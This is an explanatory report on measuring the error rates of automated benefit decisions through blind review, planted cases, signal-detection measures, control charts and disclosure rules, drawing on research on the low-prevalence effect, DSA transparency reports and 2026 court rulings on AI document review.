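Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, put people in a flight simulation for three 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel themselves while monitoring an automated engine check that sometimes failed. In the comparison groups, the engine check stayed automated throughout. In one group, everyone did the check by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then returned it to automation. In another, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over the check.

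All the groups detected few failures in their first 40 minutes with the automation. The two groups that then had ten minutes of manual control detected significantly more afterward.

This is evidence that doing a task can help people monitor a machine that does it. But the participants had hardly had time to lose a skill, and ten minutes is very little time to rebuild one. The manual work more likely renewed their attention or reminded them what a healthy engine looked like. At most 40 minutes of automation followed it, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last until the next day. The comparison groups also had no break in their routine, and some other interruption might have worked just as well.

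If blind claims help mainly by renewing attention, the agency should spread them out. Two or three a day would then improve an officer's ordinary checking more than 50 on the first of the month.

### Misses caused by rarity

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people search artificial baggage images. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, list three causes: searchers may give up too soon, change how much evidence they demand before reporting a target, or give the wrong response by mistake. Eye-tracking studies support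 the first cause. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer of the objects in each image when targets are rare. A benefits officer might similarly open fewer of the documents in a file.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Only about 1% of the mammograms in that work showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

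The readers in the second session knew they were in a study, which may have made them more willing to report a cancer. But they had the skill to see most of the cancers missed in the clinic. A low catch rate in daily work is therefore weak evidence that reviewers have lost the skill.

Some kinds of error are much rarer than errors in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Forged certificates could easily be that rare at the agency.

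Blind review makes the targets less rare. On the assumed figures, an officer checking the system's decisions is looking for the one in 36 that is wrong, while a blind reviewer is looking for the invalid claims, which are about one in nine. These are the 9,000 claims a month that the system rightly refuses and the 1,800 that it wrongly approves. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 29 publications, found that the greater the difference in rarity, the more reluctant people became to report a target. Blind reviewers should therefore be less inclined to assume that everything is fine.

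### Bursts of frequent targets

Wolfe and colleagues tested a way to counteract this effect in 2007, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the design. People first practised on 300 X-ray images of luggage, half of which contained a target. They then screened 1,000 images without feedback, and only 2% of these contained a target. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images among them, in which half the images contained a target and people got feedback on their answers. People then missed no more of the rare targets than of the frequent ones. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this was the only one of the seven changes the team tried that helped people find rare targets. The others included slower responses and two people searching together.

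But the bursts also produced more false alarms. People had become readier to report a target without becoming better at telling targets from harmless objects. Chen and Howe mention two later studies, of cervical cancer screening specialists and of baggage screeners, in which bursts improved both. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) is the baggage study. The effect of a burst also fades over a few dozen images.

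Chen and Howe tried to make it last by adding enough extra images with known targets that 44% of all images contained one. To keep the workload the same, one person read each ordinary image instead of two. In their first experiment, people took 22.8 seconds to declare an image clear instead of 13.5. In both experiments they seemed to find more targets but also to raise more false alarms, and there was no convincing sign that they had become better at telling images with targets from those without. The participants were young adults looking for letters and blurred discs, so radiologists might respond differently, but Chen and Howe advise against a clinical trial.

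Changing the instructions may achieve more. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments, each with about 40 adults, in which the effect shrank dramatically when people had to pick out the item most like a target in every image, whether or not a target was there. The agency could ask reviewers to name the piece of evidence in each file that most favours the opposite decision. It is unknown whether this would work with paperwork, but it would be easy to try.

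### What 50 blind claims a month provide

The 50 blind claims take up about 6% of a reviewer's working time each month. On average the system gets 1.4 of them wrong, or 17 a year, and in about a quarter of months a reviewer will see no errors. If upside-down pages cause a tenth of the system's errors, a reviewer will see an error of that kind about every seven months. If the agency improves the system until only 1% of its decisions are wrong, each reviewer will see an error of any kind about every two months.

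The other 48 or 49 claims are useful practice too. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* describes four experiments in which novices trained only on 14 kinds of harmless item and could then search simulated baggage effectively. An officer who has read hundreds of genuine certificates may be quicker to notice a false one. But an experienced officer probably learns very little from a claim that any competent person would approve in two minutes.

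Some regulators set a minimum amount of practice, and Gan and Gan give examples from the United States. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter (56 or 60 hours). An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty, and every operator takes an annual test and rehearses certain emergencies. An airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings within the past 90 days. The agency's reviewers do 25 hours of blind review a quarter. The minimums reflect regulators' judgement about very different jobs, so the agency can't infer from them how much practice is enough.

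A recommendation to practise isn't much use if nobody checks whether people follow it. In 2013, the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to give pilots more manual flying. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually. The agency using blind review avoids this problem because its software records every blind decision.

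Using the audit as practice also protects the practice from budget cuts, because an agency that needs blind decisions to measure its error rate has a second reason to pay for them. Gan and Gan model an organisation that weighs the cost of keeping staff in practice against the harm from missed errors. With a weak automated checker, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With a very good checker, the organisation keeps no routine practice, and catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails. These results come from assumed numbers, not from a real organisation, but the incentive to cut practice is plausible because practice looks more wasteful as the system improves.

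### Feedback, timing and harder claims

A random sample is poor for training because most of the claims are easy and reviewers get little feedback. If reviewers get 3% of claims wrong, each will disagree with the system on about three claims a month. The adjudicator will find that the system was wrong in about half of those and the reviewer in the rest. So a reviewer gets useful feedback on about three claims a month, and on the other 47 can learn only that the system agreed.

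The feedback should come from the adjudicator and cite the page and the rule that settled the claim. Reviewers who treat the machine's decision as the right answer may learn to make the same mistakes.

Caruso and colleagues found that people who got feedback after every image became more reluctant to report rare targets than people who got none, probably because nearly every message confirmed that there was nothing to find. Feedback at the end of a block of images had no such effect, though the evidence for this comes from a single publication. The agency could therefore give reviewers weekly feedback on the random sample and save immediate feedback for practice claims with a more even mix of right answers.

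The audit provides a good supply of practice claims. Each month it finds about 28 machine errors, and an adjudicator has already settled the right answer to each. The agency could give each reviewer ten claims a month that the system got wrong and the reviewer hasn't seen, plus ten similar ones that the system got right. This would take each reviewer another 3 hours and 20 minutes a month and raise the number of machine errors they see from 1.4 to 11.4. Including similar claims that the system got right would keep reviewers from learning to reject anything that looks difficult. Old errors are less useful once the agency has fixed the fault that caused them, so it should keep adding new ones.

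Extra practice claims can distort the audit even if the agency leaves them out of the calculation. As in the burst experiments, a reviewer who has just seen many invalid claims may be more likely to refuse the next one, even if it comes from the random sample. That reviewer would catch more of the system's wrong approvals and fewer of its wrong refusals. If the agency keeps the mix of claims the same every month, it is less likely to mistake a change in the reviewers for a change in the system.

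The agency could also rotate the work, giving four reviewers 250 claims each month so that everyone has a turn every five months. The total would be the same, and a supervisor could coach four people more closely than 20. But each reviewer would go four months without blind practice, which seems worse if the purpose is to prevent skill from fading. Sharing the claims among all 20 every month also lets everyone see the rarer types over time, so the agency doesn't depend on one person to recognise them.

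### Planted cases

Real errors are too rare to show how well a reviewer catches them, so the agency can plant cases with known answers among the reviewer's work, without warning. In the blind queue, a planted case tests whether the reviewer can decide the claim. In the ordinary queue, where the screen shows a wrong decision, it tests whether the reviewer catches the machine's error. A reviewer who decides 90% of planted claims correctly when blind but catches only 60% of the wrong decisions on the screen still has the skill but isn't always using it.

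Airports do something similar with a technique called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and afterwards notifies the screener that it was a test. The burst experiment with newly trained screeners suggests that frequent test images could make screeners more willing to report threats and better at recognising them. But half the images in a burst contain a target, a far higher share than an airport could use while passengers wait.

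Most forensic laboratories test their analysts openly. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) began putting mock samples into its ordinary casework in September 2015, starting with toxicology. By the end of 2016 it was doing so in five sections, and it reported that analysts in every other American crime laboratory knew when they were taking a proficiency test (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2016). From 2015 to 2018 the laboratory's quality staff submitted 973 blind samples, and its analysts completed 901. The law article *Solving Daubert’s Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that such tests will allow the laboratory to calculate error rates, which courts need to decide how much weight to give a forensic result.

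The results for firearms show how a test can make examiners look more skilled than they are. Between December 2015 and June 2021, examiners reported on 51 mock cases with no unsatisfactory results. But they called the evidence inconclusive in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. The agency's reviewers could get an equally clean record by passing every difficult claim to a senior colleague, so the agency should count those claims as well as the wrong answers.

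**Making planted claims realistic.** Evans and colleagues used real mammograms with changed names, dates of birth and reference numbers, and no radiologist reported noticing that a case didn't belong. The agency could do the same with closed claims if data protection law allows it. It should leave in the crooked scans and confusing letters, adjust the dates so that the rules in force still give the same answer, and have two adjudicators confirm that answer. Half of the planted claims should have a correct decision, or reviewers will learn that every planted claim has a wrong one.

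**Keeping planted claims out of live decisions.** The software has to stop a planted claim before it triggers a payment, a letter or a phone call to an employer. Evans and colleagues kept their planted cases out of the hospital's official results, and a radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report learned at that point that the case was a test. The agency should plant only copies of closed claims, and never put a wrong decision on a real claimant's file as a test.

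The agency should keep planted claims out of the error estimate by never including them in the sampling frame and by marking them in its record of why it selected each claim. If reviewers caught 18 of 20 planted errors and someone mistakenly counted them with the month's real ones, the estimated error rate would be 4.5% instead of 2.8%.

Planting more cases gives a faster answer but changes what reviewers expect. Evans and colleagues planted 100 over nine months, which raised the share of cancers in the radiologists' work from about 0.3% to 1%. They thought this change was too small to affect the results. The agency could plant two wrong decisions and two right ones in each reviewer's blind queue every month. This would take 40 minutes and raise the number of machine errors from 1.4 in 50 claims to 3.4 in 54.

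Reviewers will sometimes recognise a planted claim, perhaps because they remember the original. They then try harder, and the test no longer measures their ordinary work. Suppose the share of wrong decisions that reviewers ordinarily catch has fallen from 90% to 80%, but they recognise 50 of 200 planted ones and catch all of those. Their measured catch rate would be 85%, so the test would miss half of the decline. The agency could add a button for "I think this is a test" and compare how often reviewers press it on planted and real claims. If the two rates are about the same, the reviewers are guessing which claims are planted.

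The agency should tell reviewers that it plants cases, but not which ones. Chen and Howe told their participants about the extra targets because a hospital couldn't deceive its radiologists, and the participants still became more willing to report a target. Knowing about the planted cases may therefore raise the catch rate on its own, so the agency should announce the practice before it takes its first measurement.

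### Telling skill from caution

The catch rate depends on willingness to object as well as on skill. An officer who disputed every decision would catch every error. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks like this, separates skill from willingness to object by also counting false alarms, which here are correct decisions that the officer disputes.

Let *H* be the share of wrong decisions that an officer disputes (the catch rate), and let *F* be the share of right decisions that the officer disputes. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(90%) is 1.28 and *z*(10%) is −1.28. Then

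sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] ÷ 2.

Sensitivity measures how well the officer tells wrong decisions from right ones, and it is zero for someone who disputes both equally often. The criterion measures the officer's reluctance to dispute decisions. A higher value means the officer wants stronger evidence first.

The table shows two officers whose catch rate has fallen from 90% to 80% for different reasons.

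| | Wrong decisions disputed | Right decisions disputed | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both officers before | 90% | 5% | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Officer who has become reluctant to object | 80% | 2% | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Officer who has lost skill | 80% | 11% | 2.1 | 0.2 |

More practice might help the officer who has lost skill. The reluctant one may only need to hear that errors are more common than they seem, or that nobody minds a mistaken objection. The agency couldn't tell the two apart using planted wrong decisions alone, because both officers catch 80% of them.

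Applying the formulas to the rates from the mammography study gives a criterion of 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the laboratory session, so the radiologists were clearly more reluctant to report cancer in their daily work. Sensitivity was also lower in the clinic (1.4 versus 1.8), but with so few cases that gap could be due to chance. Caruso and colleagues pooled 29 publications and found that rarity had a large effect on the criterion and no reliable effect on sensitivity. They warn that small studies reported the largest shifts, so the average shift may be too high.

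For blind claims, the agency should calculate these measures from valid and invalid claims rather than from right and wrong decisions. *H* is then the share of invalid claims that the reviewer refuses, and *F* is the share of valid claims that the reviewer refuses. A reviewer who has become stricter will catch more wrong approvals and fewer wrong refusals, and this change might not show in a single catch rate, which averages the two.

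The formulas also assume that a reviewer's impressions of right decisions and of wrong decisions each follow a bell curve, and that the two curves have the same spread. The agency can check this using the confidence levels that reviewers record with each decision. If the spreads differ, the agency can use a version of the measure that allows for unequal variation.

### Why it takes 200 planted cases

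The formula used earlier for comparing two error rates also works for catch rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, the agency needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 0.1² = 196

planted wrong decisions in each period, or about 200. With two per reviewer each month, its 20 reviewers get through 40 a month, so each period lasts five months. A single reviewer would need more than eight years for each period.

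A yearly check on individuals would be too unreliable to act on. Each reviewer gets 24 planted wrong decisions a year. If the agency investigates anyone who misses five or more, it will pick out 54% of reviewers whose catch rate has fallen to 80%, but also about 8% of those still at 90%. Among 20 reviewers whose catch rate is still 90%, it would wrongly suspect one or two every year.

Pooling the results is faster but hides differences between reviewers. If 19 reviewers stay at 90% and one falls to 30%, the pooled catch rate drops only to 87%. The pooled rate may also fall when recruits replace experienced reviewers, even though nobody has got worse. The agency should therefore report separately on the reviewers who were there in both periods.

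The planted claims in the two periods also have to be equally difficult. The agency could prepare 400 wrong decisions at the start and randomly assign half to each period. This works better than writing new ones later, when the people who prepare them may have become more inventive.

Measuring sensitivity requires right decisions as well as wrong ones. Gan and Gan calculate that for a group that catches half of the errors and raises false alarms on 5% of right decisions, 100 wrong and 100 right decisions give a standard error of about 0.25. Increasing the right decisions to 400 lowers the standard error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from how rare false alarms are. With 200 wrong and 200 right decisions in each of two periods, a fall in sensitivity from 2.9 to 2.1 would be about 3.5 times its standard error, which would rarely happen by chance.

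### A trial of the remedy

Measuring a decline doesn't show whether blind review would have prevented it. Gan and Gan propose introducing an automated checking tool to teams in random order and testing people's unaided detection before and after. A separate random draw would decide which teams get extra training, to see whether the training makes up for the practice they lose.

A trial of blind review could randomly assign reviewers to three groups for a year. The first group would decide 50 claims a month without seeing the system's decision, the second would review the same number with the decision on the screen, and the third would do only its ordinary work. Comparing the first two groups would show whether reviewers need to decide claims unaided to keep their skill, or whether extra time reading claims is enough.

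All reviewers would take the same kind of test before and after the trial, each time on new claims. They would decide some claims blind and check the system's displayed decisions on the others. If the blind group did better only on the claims decided blind, practice would have preserved a skill that didn't help reviewers catch the system's errors. If the group caught more wrong decisions but also disputed more right ones, it might only have become more willing to object. The final test should come several weeks after the last blind session, so that it doesn't measure a brief rise in attention like the one that probably followed ten minutes of manual control.

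A reviewer would need about 13 hours to complete the test if each half had 20 wrong and 20 right decisions. Ten reviewers in a group would provide 200 wrong decisions of each kind, but reviewers differ, so each group would need considerably more than ten. The agency has only 20 reviewers, so it would have to run the trial jointly with other offices.

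## Acting on the results and reporting them

After each month's audit, the agency must decide whether to keep using its system, repair it or return some of its work to staff. It should set the rule for that decision before anyone sees the results, because the same figures can support opposite conclusions.

### Three rules for one result

In the month when the agency reviewed 600 approvals and 400 refusals, the estimated error rate was 1.4%, with an interval of about 0.65% to 2.15%. If the agency tolerates an error rate of up to 2%, three reasonable rules lead to three different decisions.

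| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the system if the estimate is below 2% | The estimate is 1.4% | Keep it |
| Keep the system only if the whole interval is below 2% | The interval ends at 2.15% | Suspend it |
| Keep it if the whole interval is below 2%, suspend it if the whole interval is above 2%, and otherwise review more claims | The interval includes 2% | Review more claims |

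The first rule is lenient, since a system with a true error rate of 2.5% would pass about one month in six. The second rule requires the agency to show that the system is good enough, which is hard with 1,000 reviews. A system with a true error rate of 1.4% would fail almost 60% of the time.

The third rule makes fewer mistakes of both kinds but takes more work. If the estimate stayed at 1.4%, the agency would need about 2,000 reviews in total to bring the upper limit below 2%, after adjusting for looking at the results twice. The rule also has to cover the period before the extra reviews are finished, when staff could, for example, check every refusal.

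Under a riskier rule, the agency would suspend the system only if the whole interval was above 2%. With 1,000 reviews, a system with a true rate of 2.8% would avoid suspension about 70% of the time, and the agency could make suspension even less likely by reviewing fewer claims. The second or third rule suits a new system, or one whose errors are hard to undo. The first is defensible for a system with a long record and errors that are easy to correct.

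If the agency chose its rule after seeing the results, a manager who liked the system would pick the first rule and a critic would pick the second. Smaller choices, such as how to calculate the interval, matter too. With one fewer wrong approval in the sample, the simple interval would have ended at 1.9% and the one based on Wilson intervals at 2.3%, so whether the system passed the second rule would have depended on the method.

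Each wrong approval in the sample also represents 150 claims. If an adjudicator reviewed the six wrong approvals again and decided that two were correct, the estimate would fall to 1.1% and the upper limit to 1.7%, which would pass all three rules. A second review is fair only if the adjudicator chooses the claims without regard to whether they count against the system.

The written rule should therefore state the tolerance, how to calculate the interval, the action, the deadline and who is responsible. That person shouldn't belong to the team that runs the system. EDPS describes a proposal to rotate overseers or limit their terms, so they are less likely to side with the organisation they oversee.

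### Separate limits for grave errors

An overall limit can hide a serious problem in a small group. If the share of wrong refusals doubled from 5% to 10%, the agency's overall error rate would rise only from 1.4% to 1.9%, still within the tolerance. The agency needs a separate limit for refusals.

It also needs a rule for errors that are rare but do great harm, such as wrongly refusing someone who has no other income. Suppose this happens to ten of the 10,000 people refused each month. A monthly sample of 400 refusals would include at least one of them in only about one month in three. Even if reviewers found none, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of such errors at 0.75% of refusals, or 75 people a month.

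A percentage limit is of little use for errors this rare. A better rule is to search for similar errors whenever one is confirmed. On these figures, there is less than a 1% chance that a year's samples would contain no such error. The agency should define a grave error beforehand, and the adjudicator should record how serious an error is before learning who made it.

### Control charts

A rule applied to one month at a time may miss a slow decline. Factories watch for this with control charts, which plot each new measurement against limits that chance alone would rarely cross. The agency could set its upper limit three standard errors above the usual rate, at 1.4% + 3 × 0.38%, or about 2.5%. If the system stayed stable, a monthly rate would cross that limit about once in 20 years. If the error rate doubled to 2.8%, the chart would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting it in the first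 month, but a rise to 2.0% would take about eight months to detect on average.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at detecting small, lasting changes because it adds up the evidence from successive months. To watch for a rise from 1.4% to 2.0%, the agency uses the midpoint, 1.7%, as a reference. Each month it adds the estimate minus 1.7% to a running total, which it resets to zero if it falls below zero. It investigates when the total exceeds, say, 1.2 percentage points. Estimates of 1.9%, 2.3%, 1.8% and 2.2% would add 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5 points. The total of 1.4 points would trigger an investigation in the fourth month, although no single estimate exceeded 2.5%. On average, this chart would detect the rise to 2.0% in about five months.

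An alarm may mean that the system has got worse, that reviewers have become stricter, or that the month's claims were harder. To find the cause, the agency can check how reviewers did on planted claims and whether the mix of claims changed. A control chart compares the system only with its own past, so a system that is always wrong 5% of the time will never raise an alarm. The agency therefore still needs its fixed tolerance of 2%.

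### Correcting past decisions

The 20 wrong refusals in the sample represent about 500 in the month. If the agency corrects only those 20, about 480 other people stay unpaid. It has to find out what caused the errors and search all its decisions for other errors with the same cause.

The sample can also show whether that search worked. Suppose the agency traces eight of the 20 to one fault. Each sampled refusal represents 25, so the fault probably caused about 200 wrong refusals that month, with a 95% interval of roughly 100 to 390. If a search of all 10,000 refusals finds only 60, it has probably missed some. The agency should then search every month back to when the fault began, which may be long before the audit found it.

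Wrong approvals need more care, because correcting them may mean asking people to repay money they have already spent. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, shows the danger of automating this step. It compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and often issued debt notices when the two differed. According to the EDPS, many employees processed the notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The agency should have a person examine the evidence in each case and decide whether to demand repayment.

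### When the system or the rules change

An error rate describes the version of the system that made the decisions. If the rate was 1.4% for three months and an update raised it to 4% in the fourth, the four-month average would be about 2%, which would make the new version look tolerable. The agency should start a new estimate after each update and review more claims in the first weeks.

Some changes are hard to notice. Yorke ran GPT-4o five times on the same 1,200 parliamentary questions, with the same settings each time, chosen to vary its answers as little as possible. Any two runs still differed on 2.78% of labels on average. Because she had called the model by a general name instead of a dated version, she also couldn't rule out that it had changed since her original experiment five months earlier. The agency should use dated versions where it can. It should also save each decision when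 the system makes it, because running the claim again later may produce a different one.

There is an efficient way to compare two versions. The agency runs both on the same 100,000 claims and has reviewers decide, blind, a random sample of the claims on which they differ. Since each decision is yes or no, exactly one version is right on each of these. Suppose the versions differ on 3,000 claims, and in a sample of 300 the new version is right on 180 and the old one on 120. The new version's error rate is then lower by

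(180 − 120) ÷ 300 × 3% = 0.6 percentage points,

with a margin of about ±0.33 points. Comparing two ordinary monthly samples of 1,000 would give a margin of more than one point. But this method measures only the difference between the versions. It can't detect errors that both make, so the agency still needs its random sample.

The agency also needs a new estimate when the benefit rules change, because the change affects which decisions are wrong. If the agency starts accepting an employer's letter in place of a medical certificate, a refusal that was right under the old rules may now be wrong. Reviewers should apply the rules in force on the day of the decision, and adjudicators should recheck the answers to planted claims.

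The agency also needs a new baseline for its control charts after each change, but it should keep the same tolerance. If the tolerance were reset too, the error rate could rise slightly with every update without ever exceeding a limit.

### What an audit report should contain

An outsider can't judge an error rate without knowing how the agency measured it. The table lists what a report should state and gives an example of what leaving out each item could hide.

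| What the report should state | What leaving it out could hide |
|---|---|
| The sampling frame: which decisions, from which dates, and how many | The list omits 3,000 applications a month that the software closes as incomplete |
| How the agency drew the sample, and who drew it | Managers drew five samples and kept the lowest result, which would typically be about 1.0% if the true rate were 1.4% |
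| What reviewers couldn't see | Reviewers saw the decisions and accepted half of the wrong ones, so a true rate of 2.8% became 1.4% |
| The number of claims, reviews and errors in each stratum | The overall rate is 1.4%, but 5% of refusals are wrong |
| The interval and the method used to calculate it | The estimate is below the tolerance, but the upper limit is above it |
| The reviewers' accuracy, and how the agency measured it | Reviewers caught only two-thirds of the errors, so a true rate of 2.1% became 1.4% |
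| Who settled disagreements, and what they could see | The team that runs the system settled disputes in its own favour |
| Every sampled claim left out, and why | The agency dropped 50 claims with missing files, most of which the system had got wrong |

The counts are especially useful because readers who have them for both approvals and refusals can recalculate the estimate and its interval, which they can't do from "98.6% accurate" alone.

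The report should also give the system's version, the rule for action and the date the agency adopted that rule. Yorke proposes a similar short record that includes the tested version, the exclusions, the person responsible and what would trigger further action, but she hasn't tested whether such records improve scrutiny. Claimants' files have to stay private, so an agency that wants outsiders to check individual decisions would need to give an independent auditor access to those files.

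### What online platforms publish

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, but at first it left almost all the details open. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, objected that the law didn't specify which data platforms should test on or how they should establish the right answers. They also considered accuracy alone a poor measure when one kind of content is much more common than the other. If most content is acceptable, for example, a filter that removes nothing could score very well.

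The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) addresses part of this criticism by setting standard templates, which the largest platforms first had to use for the second half of 2025. For each moderation system, a platform has to report accuracy, precision (the share of removed content that really broke the rules) and recall, and describe how it calculated them. Information about the accuracy of its human reviewers is optional. The instructions for these figures don't require platforms to use a random sample or to report whether reviewers saw the automated decision first.

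The instructions also ask for recall "for automatically removed content", which is odd because recall also depends on the rule-breaking posts that the system left up.

TikTok's figures show how hard such numbers are to interpret. The company removed about 112 million pieces of content in the second half of 2025, and automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review, according to Social Media Today. TikTok put the precision of its automated decisions at 97.6%. If both percentages apply to all 112 million removals, about 2.5 million automated removals were wrong.

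Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* describes the 97.6% as decisions "later confirmed as accurate". That could mean that people judged a random sample without seeing the decisions, that they looked at each removal and agreed with it, or only that nobody successfully appealed. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy rate of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. The lower figure for the second half doesn't show that moderation got worse, because accuracy and precision are different measures and the later report covered comments for the first time.

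Appeals produce a very different figure. Independent dispute bodies in the EU overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Both figures could be right, since the disputed decisions aren't a random sample of all the platforms' decisions.

*The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, by Davy, shows how little we can learn from such counts. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. This suggests that Meta removed more innocent posts, but doesn't show how many. In 2019, experts commissioned by Meta recommended that it publish precision and recall, which it already used internally. Davy says it still hasn't published them.

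Davy calls the accuracy figures published under the DSA so far "essentially meaningless" and says the new templates didn't change the definitions of the metrics. That understates what changed, since platforms must now report precision and recall by name. But his main complaint still holds, because each platform still chooses how to decide which removals were correct.

A common format also makes it easy to mistakenly compare figures measured in different ways. A dashboard by Kieran Maynard brings together reports from 33 services, including their accuracy, precision and recall, but leaves out the platforms' explanatory notes. In the template, those notes explain each indicator, so a reader of the dashboard could easily compare a figure from a blind random sample with one from appeals.

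Outsiders can't readily do the audit. Platforms have to send the EU a record of each moderation action for a public database, and Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million of these records from eight platforms for the second half of 2025. Nobody can draw a sample from these records and decide the cases again, because the records don't contain the posts or link to them. They also cover only content that platforms acted on, so they don't show what the platforms missed. The records can arrive late. X sent almost none in the first 56 days, and its median delay was 30.9 days. Trujillo and colleagues found problems with consistency and completeness at all eight platforms.

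DWP is more open about blinding, since it states publicly that staff reviewing Universal Credit advances see no risk rating. It is unclear how far AI laboratories check their own safety filters this way. If one conversation in 100,000 were dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none, so a laboratory would need to sample suspicious conversations more heavily. It would also have to protect the privacy of users whose conversations reviewers read.

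### Two rulings on disclosure

In the summer of 2026, the federal court for the Northern District of California issued two rulings, days apart, on how much one side in a lawsuit must reveal about its document review. The rulings had different outcomes.

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers accuse LinkedIn of monopolising a market. LinkedIn searched its files with 25 sets of keywords and had a generative AI tool, Relativity aiR, make the final decision on which of the documents it found were relevant. In its disclosure, LinkedIn told the subscribers that people were checking samples of each type of decision, but not whether those people could see the tool's decisions. The subscribers asked for the results, including elusion estimates, the tool's error rate and the number of human reviewers.

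Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, explain her two reasons. First, an earlier order in the case required LinkedIn only to disclose that it would use such software, which it had done. Second, a party that wants to examine its opponent's search has to point to a specific deficiency, and the subscribers had pointed only to the number of documents, 204,444.

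Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) approves of the judge's decision to apply the same standards to AI as to older search tools. The decision also has a practical justification, since arguments about searches can become expensive lawsuits of their own. But the requirement to show a deficiency is hard for the other side to meet, because the best evidence may be among the documents it never receives. If the tool had set aside 150,000 documents and 2% of them were relevant, 3,000 relevant documents would be missing, and the subscribers might have no specific gap to point to.

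The subscribers also objected to the keyword search, which removed documents before the AI tool was run. Judge Beeler allowed it because they hadn't argued that the keywords were too narrow, and because running the tool on several terabytes of files would have been a substantial burden. Any relevant documents that the keywords missed would be outside the sampling frame, so LinkedIn's elusion estimates wouldn't have counted them.

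In *FTC v. Uber*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) objected to the range of documents it was getting. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 2 July 2026 the court ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of the documents its reviewers had marked irrelevant when training the search software. The FTC could then see how the reviewers had separated relevant documents from irrelevant ones. But the sample came from the training documents, not from everything the software later rejected, so it couldn't show how many relevant documents the software had missed.

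The two rulings therefore conflict less than they seem to. They concerned different samples, and in *Schulte* an order set out what each party had to disclose. Berman and colleagues expect courts to keep reaching different conclusions where the parties have no agreement on disclosure. A party that wants to see its opponent's error estimates should ask for them before the search begins. In the Broiler Chicken case, an order that set out the test in advance let the parties do this.

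### What laws and official guidance require

Auditing an AI system by random or blind sampling would make it easier to meet several duties in the EU's AI Act, though the Act doesn't require such an audit. The Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used to decide who is eligible for public benefits. Yorke notes that developers have to test these systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and declare their accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must allow effective human oversight, which includes overseers being aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the systems have to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support, and suspend use in certain dangerous situations.

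These duties don't fully apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law that entered into force that month had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Once the rules apply, many developers will still assess their own systems. A public body that builds a tool on a model it bought and puts it into service under its own name may count as the developer, so the same body could choose the threshold, run the test and judge the result.

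The British government's *AI Playbook* tells public bodies to find objective measures for AI outputs but doesn't prescribe any. The government's AI testing framework gives an example in which a system passes if reviewers judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. Yorke describes this figure as illustrative, and a body that copied it would still have to choose a sample size and a rule for deciding whether the result is a pass. If reviewers accepted 42 of 50 outputs, the estimate would be 84%, but the 95% interval would run from 71% to 92%, so the true rate could be below 80%.

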